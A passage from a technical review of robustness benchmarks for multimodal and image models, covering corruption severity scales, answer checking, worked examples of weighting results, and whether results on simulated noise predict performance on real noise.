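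(clean score − damaged score) ÷ clean score.

Dividing by the clean score makes tasks with different measures easier to compare, but it ignores how often a model would be right by guessing. If accuracy on true-or-false questions falls from 80% to 60%, the model has lost 25% of its score but two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The same fall on questions with 20 possible answers is also a 25% loss, but the model keeps most of its advantage.

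Models in the study were more sensitive to damaged images than to damaged text. Zoom blur was the most harmful image corruption, and errors in single letters did more harm than changes to words or sentences. But as in MultiBench, the severity levels for images and text are not on a common scale.

*Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MMCBench for models that turn text into images or speech, or the reverse. It has 23 text, 29 image and 16 speech corruptions, each at a light and a heavy level. Because these tasks have no single correct answer to score against, MMCBench measures how similar a model's output from a corrupted input is to the original clean input, or to the model's output from that clean input.

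Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always writes poor captions can be perfectly consistent when compared only with itself. Comparing its output with the original input avoids this problem but mixes robustness with general ability. On difficult images, the captioning model CogVLM scored 887 out of 2,900 with light damage and 815 with heavy damage, a drop of 8%. An older model, ViT-GPT2, scored 399 and 357, a drop of 11%. Since the drops are similar, most of the difference in the models' totals probably comes from how well they write captions. Scoring each model on undamaged images would help separate robustness from captioning ability.

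MiniGPT-v2 came last, partly because it tended not to caption damaged images. That is a fault if people can still recognise the picture, but it may be the right response if they can't.

### Checking that the answer survives

Severe damage can destroy the information needed to answer a question or change the right answer. Qiu and colleagues guarded against this in their text tests by using a language model to measure how similar in meaning each damaged sentence was to the original. If the similarity was too low, they damaged the sentence again, up to 100 times, and discarded it if every attempt failed.

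An automatic check takes little effort, but typos may affect the model that does the checking. It could reject a misspelt sentence that people read easily, or accept one in which a single changed word reverses the meaning. The check also removes some of the most severe text damage, which may have contributed to the finding that models are more robust to damaged text than to damaged images.

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCEval, a benchmark built from 273 questions with text, sound and pictures. It has 14 kinds of damage at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. As part of the checking, human reviewers looked at 19,944 damaged pictures and sound clips and kept the 80.5% they could still interpret. The share they kept fell from 95.6% at severity 10 to 87.1% at 30, 75.3% at 50 and 63.9% at 70.

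Discarding uninterpretable examples makes the remaining test easier. At severity 70, the reviewers rejected 83% of the pictures with hidden areas, so the results for this fault come from the few pictures in which something useful was still visible. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the measured losses for the four most affected kinds of damage as lower limits. They didn't have people review each damaged text, because they consider the text changes readable by design, but they separately assess whether the original answers remain defensible.

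Another solution is to keep the damaged examples and change the answer key. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) starts with video, sound and text about the same thing, such as a barking dog. It replaces the content of one, two or all three with something else, which creates mismatches rather than noise. For each combination, people decide whether the evidence still supports an answer or the model should decline to give one.

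When two of the three inputs were replaced, people thought declining to answer was right in at most 4% of cases, compared with about 98% when all three were replaced. The ten models declined too often with two inputs replaced and too rarely with all three replaced. Replacing only the text lowered their accuracy by 19.5 points on average, compared with 6.1 points for only the video and very little for only the sound. Al Nazi and colleagues had checked that people could identify the subject about equally well from each input alone (93% to 95% of the time), so the models' dependence on text can't be explained by the text being clearer.

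The table summarises how the suites differ.

| Suite | What gets damaged | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBench (Liang and colleagues) | Raw data or features, separately and together | 0 to 1, as a probability or a noise scale | Area relative to late fusion |
| Image-text study (Qiu and colleagues) | Raw images or text, separately | Five levels for most corruptions | Share of the clean score lost |
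| MMCBench (Zhang and colleagues) | Raw text, images or speech, separately | Light and heavy | Similarity to the clean input or output |
| OpenVNA (Yuan and colleagues) | Raw video or features | A separate range for each noise | Average accuracy over the range |
| SCEval (Kang and colleagues) | Text, pictures and sound, separately and together | 10, 30, 50 and 70 | Accuracy lost |
| OMD-Bench (Al Nazi and colleagues) | The whole content of one or more inputs | Number of inputs replaced | Accuracy, including declining to answer |

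### Setting the severity levels

The SCEval results show that using the same severity numbers for every kind of damage doesn't make the levels equal. The next table gives the average loss of the 14 SCEval models at severity 70, calculated from the published results.

| Damage at severity 70 | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Noise in the picture | 11.4 |
| Missing words | 11.3 |
| Muted sound | 7.5 |
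| Hidden areas of the picture | 3.0 |
| Low resolution | 0.8 |
| Distorted sound | 0.6 |

We can't tell from these figures whether the models are robust to distorted sound or 70 is a mild distortion setting. There are two reasonable ways to make levels comparable.

One way to match noise levels across modalities is to set them by how often they occur. Engineers can measure the signal-to-noise ratio in a large sample of real recordings and set the levels at, say, the median, the worst 10% and the worst 1%. They can do the same with blur length in real photographs. The worst 10% of sounds and the worst 10% of pictures are then equally common, so a difference in accuracy between them is one that users will notice.

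The other is to use human performance. Suppose people answer 95% of questions correctly when the speech is 10 dB louder than the noise and 85% when the two are equally loud. A straight line between these results puts 90% at 5 dB. If people also answer 95% correctly with a blur 4 pixels long and 80% with one 12 pixels long, the same calculation puts 90% at about 6.7 pixels. These two settings are equally hard for people, so a model that does much worse on one has a weakness that people don't share.

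Human calibration works only for inputs that people can interpret, which excludes most force-sensor readings and many medical signals. It also does not measure how often a fault occurs. A benchmark could use human calibration to choose the levels and field data to weight them.

Joint tests need separate severity levels for each modality, because a test that always raises both together can miss the worst combination. With severe noise in the picture, all 14 models in SCEval did worse when 30% of the text was damaged than when 70% was. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely on the picture differently when the text is visibly broken.

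### Designing a benchmark for one system

One example is an app for technicians who repair factory pumps. A technician films a pump with a phone, asks a question aloud and types the part number, and a model answers. All the figures in this example are invented.

1. Describe the deployment. The developers list the phones, factories, users and tasks, and establish what reaches the model after compression and transmission. This rules out inverted colours and mirror images, but adds gloves, dark corners, oil on the lens and vibrating floors.

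2. Collect real failures. They take a random sample of 2,000 requests, 50 from each of 40 technicians, because complaints would over-represent spectacular faults. Requests from the same person resemble one another. If their correlation is 0.1, the formula for averaging correlated readings makes the sample worth about 340 independent requests (2,000 ÷ [1 + 49 × 0.1]). A fault found in 10% of requests then has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, rather than the 0.7 that 2,000 independent requests would give.

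3. Fit a noise model to each modality. For pictures, they measure each phone's sensor noise and estimate blur kernels from real videos. For sound, they record pumps, room echoes and technicians speaking over the machinery, so that the raised voices are real. For text, they compare mistyped part numbers with the corrected ones. MulTypo would be unsuitable here because it leaves numbers alone, and on a phone's number pad the 5 is next to the 2, 4, 6 and 8.

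4. Set the severities. In the sample, the median signal-to-noise ratio is 12 dB, the worst 10% of recordings are below 3 dB and the worst 1% are below −4 dB. These become the three levels for sound, and the developers use the same percentiles for blur. If the sample has too few extreme cases to estimate the worst 1%, they find the level at which experienced technicians start to fail.

5. Add joint failures. Loud noise affects 6% of requests and serious blur affects 5%. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.3% of requests, but in the sample they coincide in 2%, because a running pump is noisy and also shakes the phone. To preserve this link, the developers copy the noise level and the blur from the same real request when they damage a test example.

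6. Check the answers. Two technicians see only the damaged version of each example. If they can still answer, the example keeps its answer. If a typing error has produced another valid part number, the right response may be to point out that the number doesn't match the pump in the video. If nobody can tell what the video shows, the right response is to ask for another one. Suppose this applies to 40 of 100 severely blurred videos, and the model answers 45 of the other 60 correctly but asks for a new video in only 10 of the 40 cases. Its accuracy is 55%. Discarding the 40 unreadable videos would have raised it to 75%.

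7. Report each corruption separately. The developers publish the clean result, the result for every fault and severity, and the share of requests affected. If they generate several random versions of one example, they average those first, as Kang and colleagues do, because the versions are not independent.

The results might look like this, with the severity levels combined to save space:

| Condition | Share of requests | Accuracy |
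|---|---|---|
| No serious fault | 85% | 90% |
| Typing error only | 6% | 84% |
| Loud noise only | 4% | 78% |
| Blur only | 3% | 70% |
| Loud noise and blur | 2% | 45% |

Weighting each accuracy by its share of requests gives an overall accuracy of 87.7%, while an unweighted average of the four faults gives 69.3%. The weighted figure is the better estimate of what users will experience, but it barely reflects the combination of noise and blur, which affects 2% of requests and causes 9% of the errors. If the developers publish the accuracy for each condition, a factory with noisier pumps can recalculate the average using its own shares.

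Each row also needs roughly 680 independent examples to estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence. Only about 40 of the 2,000 requests in the sample have both noise and blur, so the developers would have to simulate most of the test examples for that row.

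## Whether results on simulated noise carry over to real noise

The developers of the pump app would have to simulate most of their test examples that have both noise and blur, and most robustness benchmarks rely on simulation too. Testing a model on simulated noise can predict how well it will cope with real noise, and training on simulated noise can help it cope better. Noise that works for one purpose may not work for the other. For example, random letter errors don't look much like human typos, but Karpukhin and colleagues found them useful for training translation models.

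### Predicting performance on natural data

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison, covering 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included adversarial attacks and 38 types of corruption, among them those in ImageNet-C. The natural conditions came from seven tests made of unedited pictures, including ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs meant to reproduce ImageNet's test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

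A model's accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2, at least for models without special training. Taori and colleagues tested whether results on simulated corruption could improve that prediction. They measured each model's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy exceeds what its clean accuracy would predict, on both corrupted pictures and ImageNetV2. Among models with special training or extra data, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. When they used adversarial attacks instead of corruption, the correlation was −0.05.

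Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on new datasets better than the average did. But models trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. Training on much larger and more varied collections of images helped most, but only a little. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

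The photographs in ImageNetV2 weren't chosen for being blurred, dark or grainy, so these discouraging results mostly show that coping with simulated noise doesn't prepare a model for different choices of scene and object.

### A test on real blur

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* by comparing real blur with simulated blur. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for object names together with the word "blurry", and tested ten classifiers on these photographs and on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C. The table shows error rates for five of the classifiers. AugMix trains a network on random combinations of simple edits, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of tones. DeepAugment distorts training pictures by passing them through a second network with randomly altered internal values.

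| Model | Clean pictures | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50 with both | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network) | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

The ten models came in nearly the same order on both kinds of blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. Better general accuracy can't explain the best result, because the network trained with both methods did slightly worse than the plain ResNet-50 on clean pictures.

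The size of the improvement carried over less well. Using both methods lowered the error rate by 20 points on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur, though the two tests cover different sets of objects, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The middle of the ranking is also uncertain, because four of the ten models were within 0.6 points of one another and each error rate, measured on 1,000 photographs, has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

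Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a "controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". Their photographs support this for blur, but they didn't run the same test for noise, weather or compression.

The two studies are compatible if results on simulated noise predict how a model handles the real effect being imitated, but not how it handles other changes. Hendrycks and colleagues found evidence of this in a test on shop fronts from Google Street View. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures from North America had an error rate of 27.2% on pictures from the same region, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France. The best of four ways of altering the training pictures lowered the error rate on French pictures only to 55.4%. French shops have different architecture and signs, which a network doesn't learn from distorted pictures of American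 shops.

### Real weather and controlled cameras

A simulation named after a real condition can still imitate the wrong effect. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the Cityscapes set of street photographs. The simulated conditions were the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, applied at the middle severity to other Cityscapes photographs. The real fog, rain, snow and night images came from a dataset called ACDC. The table shows how closely the models' scores on simulated and real conditions were correlated.

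| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues take the first figure as support for using synthetic corruptions. But they correlated the raw scores, whereas Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy. If the simulated and real scores each had a correlation of 0.87 with clean accuracy and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would still be 0.87 × 0.87, or 0.76. The overall figure therefore can't show that testing with corruptions adds any information to an ordinary test.

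The differences between conditions are more informative. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it unsurprisingly failed to predict performance at night. Its fog corruption does not vary with distance, which may be why it predicted performance in real fog poorly. The frost corruption was a better predictor for real fog, although it overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost on the scene.

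Another approach is to create the fault in a real camera. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) did this to build ImageNet-ES, described in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with different ISO settings, shutter speeds and apertures. In the test set, the shutter speed ranged from a quarter of a second to a thousandth, and the aperture from f/5 to f/16. Together these change the amount of light that reaches the sensor by a factor of about 2,560. Some of the photographs lost essential features of the object.

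This method produces real sensor noise and real clipping, and researchers know the correct label because they know the original picture. Baek and colleagues found that common ways of editing training pictures didn't prepare models for these changes. When they added photographs taken under varied light and camera settings to the edited pictures, models became more robust on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C.

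The studio setup is artificial too. A picture on a screen doesn't move, so a slow shutter brightens it without the motion blur that a moving subject would cause. The screen also gives off its own light, which reduces the effect of the lamps. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light, taken under six lighting conditions. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects are printed pictures, so they are still flat.

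There seems to be no published comparison like these for multimodal models that tests the same fault in simulated and recorded form. Saxena and colleagues used only simulated distortions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that vision-language models are fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training pictures contain many examples. If so, a good score may reflect familiarity with a particular effect and may not extend to rarer faults. In speech recognition, the CHiME-3 results showed that a method can rank first on simulated recordings and last on real ones.

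### Training on one noise and meeting another

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on one type of image distortion could outperform people on that type but did very badly on others. For instance, training on salt-and-pepper noise didn't help with uniform noise (which changes every pixel by a random amount within a fixed range), even though the two look similar to most people.

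Later results are less bleak. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random number close to 1, and tested it on ImageNet-C. The table shows their average results for each of the benchmark's four groups of corruptions. The figures are corruption errors, scaled so that AlexNet's is 100, and lower is better.

| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
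|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 |
| Speckle noise | 51.0 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 55.8 |

Training on speckle noise helped a great deal with the three other kinds of noise, including impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper. It helped little with blur, and not at all with zoom blur or fog. A plausible reason is that all four noises disturb pixels separately, so a network can resist them by relying more on averages over neighbouring pixels. This doesn't help against blur, because blur has already averaged those pixels.

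Varied training distortions helped more broadly than realistic ones. AugMix and DeepAugment don't imitate camera faults or use any of ImageNet-C's corruptions, but together they reduced errors in every group of corruptions and gave the best result on real blurry photographs. Similarly, for translation models, including deletions in the training noise mattered more than making typos follow the keyboard layout. Realism seems to matter more when the task is to remove noise, since denoisers trained on realistic camera noise clearly beat those trained on Gaussian noise.

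### What modality dropout teaches

Training with modality dropout requires the model to give the right answer from whichever inputs remain. This makes it less likely to rely on one dominant input.

Suppose two sensors both report a quantity y exactly, where y has mean 0 and variance 1, and a model predicts y as a weighted sum of the two readings. With complete data, any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. Training might produce weights of 1 and 0, and the model would then fail completely if it lost the first sensor.

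Now suppose training deletes each sensor independently half the time. The best weights are equal, and if each is w, the expected squared error is

¼(1 − 2w)² + ½(1 − w)² + ¼.

The terms cover the cases where both sensors work, one works and neither works. The error is smallest at w = 2/3, so the model now uses both sensors. It gives each more weight than the 1/2 that would suit complete data, because it has to rely more on one sensor when the other is missing.

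Noise calls for the opposite adjustment. If one sensor at random always has an added error with variance 1, the expected squared error is

(1 − 2w)² + w²,

which is smallest at w = 0.4. At that weight the error is 0.20. Weights of 1/2 would give 0.25, and the 2/3 that the model learned from dropout would give 0.56. In this example, training for missing sensors more than doubles the error on noisy ones.

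A neural network is more flexible than this. It can treat a row of zeros as a sign of absence and learn a different rule for each combination of inputs. But modality dropout never trains it on inputs that are present but wrong. It sometimes helps with such inputs anyway, as with CMT, the car-sensor program that coped best with misalignment, but not always. In the OpenVNA tests, training with dropped features helped with noisy sound but not with damaged video.

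### A method whose advantage depends on the test

Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *InfMasking*, use a finer version of the same idea: they hide random parts of each modality's features, combine what is left, and train the model to reach the right answer from many such partial views. They also derive a formula that approximates using infinitely many views. On complete data, their method raised average accuracy over five datasets from 68.1% to 71.7%. Simply averaging over a few random masks raised it to 70.8%, three quarters of the full gain.

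They then damaged either the text or the picture features in four of the datasets, at four strengths, which makes 32 settings for each type of damage. The table shows how often their model was more accurate than the same network without the new training.

| Damage | Settings in which InfMasking was more accurate |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32 of 32 |
| Blocks of features removed | 29 of 32 |
| Random features removed | 28 of 32, with one tie |
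| Whole modality removed | 27 of 32 |

InfMasking came out ahead in every test with Gaussian noise, but it was less accurate when the text was completely removed, both on the MOSI opinion videos (47.3%, compared with 53.2%) and on MAMI, a dataset of hateful content (61.5%, compared with 64.9%). Testing only Gaussian noise would have missed this weakness. InfMasking's training hides parts of a modality, so the model may rarely have been trained with one missing entirely.

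These two weaknesses could account for all five losses. If the strength of the damage is the share of examples that lose the modality, accuracy changes linearly between the complete and fully missing cases. InfMasking led by 3.0 points on complete MOSI data and trailed by 5.9 without text, so its lead would disappear when 34% of the text was missing. On MAMI the same calculation gives 64%. With strengths of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, InfMasking would lose three times on MOSI and twice on MAMI. The 32 settings therefore provide far fewer than 32 independent pieces of evidence. The MOSI losses also may not matter much, because both models' accuracy was close to chance on a two-answer task.

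The perfect record under Gaussian noise should also be read with care, because it measures accuracy rather than resistance to noise. In a separate test on MOSI, Wen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the text input. InfMasking's lead grew from 3.0 points without noise to 5.7 with light noise, then fell to 2.8 with the heaviest noise. At that level, both models had lost about 23% of their original accuracy, and InfMasking led because it had been more accurate without noise.

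### Recognising a bad modality

A system can respond to a bad modality by filling it in from the others or by giving it less weight. Both responses depend on knowing that it is bad. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity with independent errors of variance 1. Averaging them gives an error variance of 0.5. If a fault raises the second sensor's error variance to 9 and the system carries on averaging, the result is

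(1 + 9) ÷ 4 = 2.5,

which is worse than using the first sensor alone. If the system knows about the fault, it can give the second sensor a weight of 0.1 and reach 0.9.

An imperfect fault detector can still reduce error. Suppose the fault is present 10% of the time, and a detector catches 80% of faults but raises a false alarm 10% of the time when the sensor is healthy. If the system ignores the second sensor whenever the alarm sounds, its average error variance is 0.625, compared with 0.70 without a detector and 0.55 with a perfect one. The detector helps even though more than half of its alarms are false, because a false alarm adds only 0.5 to the error variance, while an undetected fault adds 1.5.

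A degraded reading can be harder to detect than a missing one. Baek and colleagues tested methods for recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. These methods clearly separated ordinary pictures from pictures of unfamiliar things, but their scores for ImageNet-ES photographs were spread across the whole range in between. Any cut-off would therefore accept many bad photographs or reject many good ones. Baek and colleagues suggest calling a photograph bad only when the particular model gets it wrong. This definition is sensible for research, but a system in use doesn't know the right answer, so it has to estimate which photographs will cause errors.

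Models don't always learn to discount an input, even when it is always weak. *Diversity through Bounded Agreement* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for COMPASS, a system that recognises human activities from radar, Wi-Fi signals and radio tags. Radar and Wi-Fi together gave 91.9% accuracy, but adding the radio tags, which reached only 44.2% by themselves, lowered it to 90.5%. With a different training method from Xia and colleagues, adding the tags raised accuracy from 94.4% to 95.0%. An input that is weak only some of the time is likely to be harder for models to handle than one that is always weak.

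### Four ways to check a simulation

The cheapest check is to measure the distance between the distributions of real and simulated noise, as Abdelhamed and colleagues did for phone cameras with KL divergence. This catches errors in the strength and spread of common noise, but it can miss rare faults. Suppose a serious fault affects 1% of real recordings and a simulation includes it in only 0.01%. If everything else matches, the divergence is

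0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.9999) = 0.036.

Gaussian noise that is 28% too strong has a larger divergence, about 0.052, but would hardly affect most models. Divergence measures how different the noise is, not how much the difference affects a model.

People can also judge whether simulated examples look or sound real, as they did for MulTypo's typing errors. They can spot absurdities that a histogram wouldn't show, such as rain falling indoors. But people and models respond to different things. The simulated snow in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues looks different from real snow to people, yet it was the best predictor in the table. Baek and colleagues found that the camera settings that gave a model its best results weren't necessarily the ones people would find attractive. A simulation can therefore be useful even if people find it unrealistic, and people may accept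 one that lacks a pattern only a model picks up.

Comparing how several models rank on simulated noise and on real noise directly tests whether simulated results predict real ones. This is the right check for choosing between models, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model is good enough to release, because a simulation can rank every model correctly and still overstate all their accuracies by 20 points. The result also depends on which models are compared. A mixture of very good and very poor models will usually produce a high correlation, even if the simulation can't distinguish between the good ones. Agreement can also be accidental, as it may be for frost and fog, and could then disappear with the next generation of models.

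The most direct way to check whether training on simulated noise helps with real noise is to train one model with the simulation and one without it, then test both on recorded failures. This measures the benefit developers want, but it doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic, since AugMix and DeepAugment improve results on blurry photographs without imitating blur. There may also be too few recordings to detect small improvements. With 100 independent failures, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A fault that stops the recording, such as a flat battery, may leave no data to test on.

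The way developers collect failures also matters. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to guessing on it, while for stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A company creates the same kind of test when it gathers failures from its current product's error reports. Almost any new model will look like a great improvement on that test, because it contains only examples the old model got wrong. Random samples of real use avoid this problem but contain fewer failures for the same effort.
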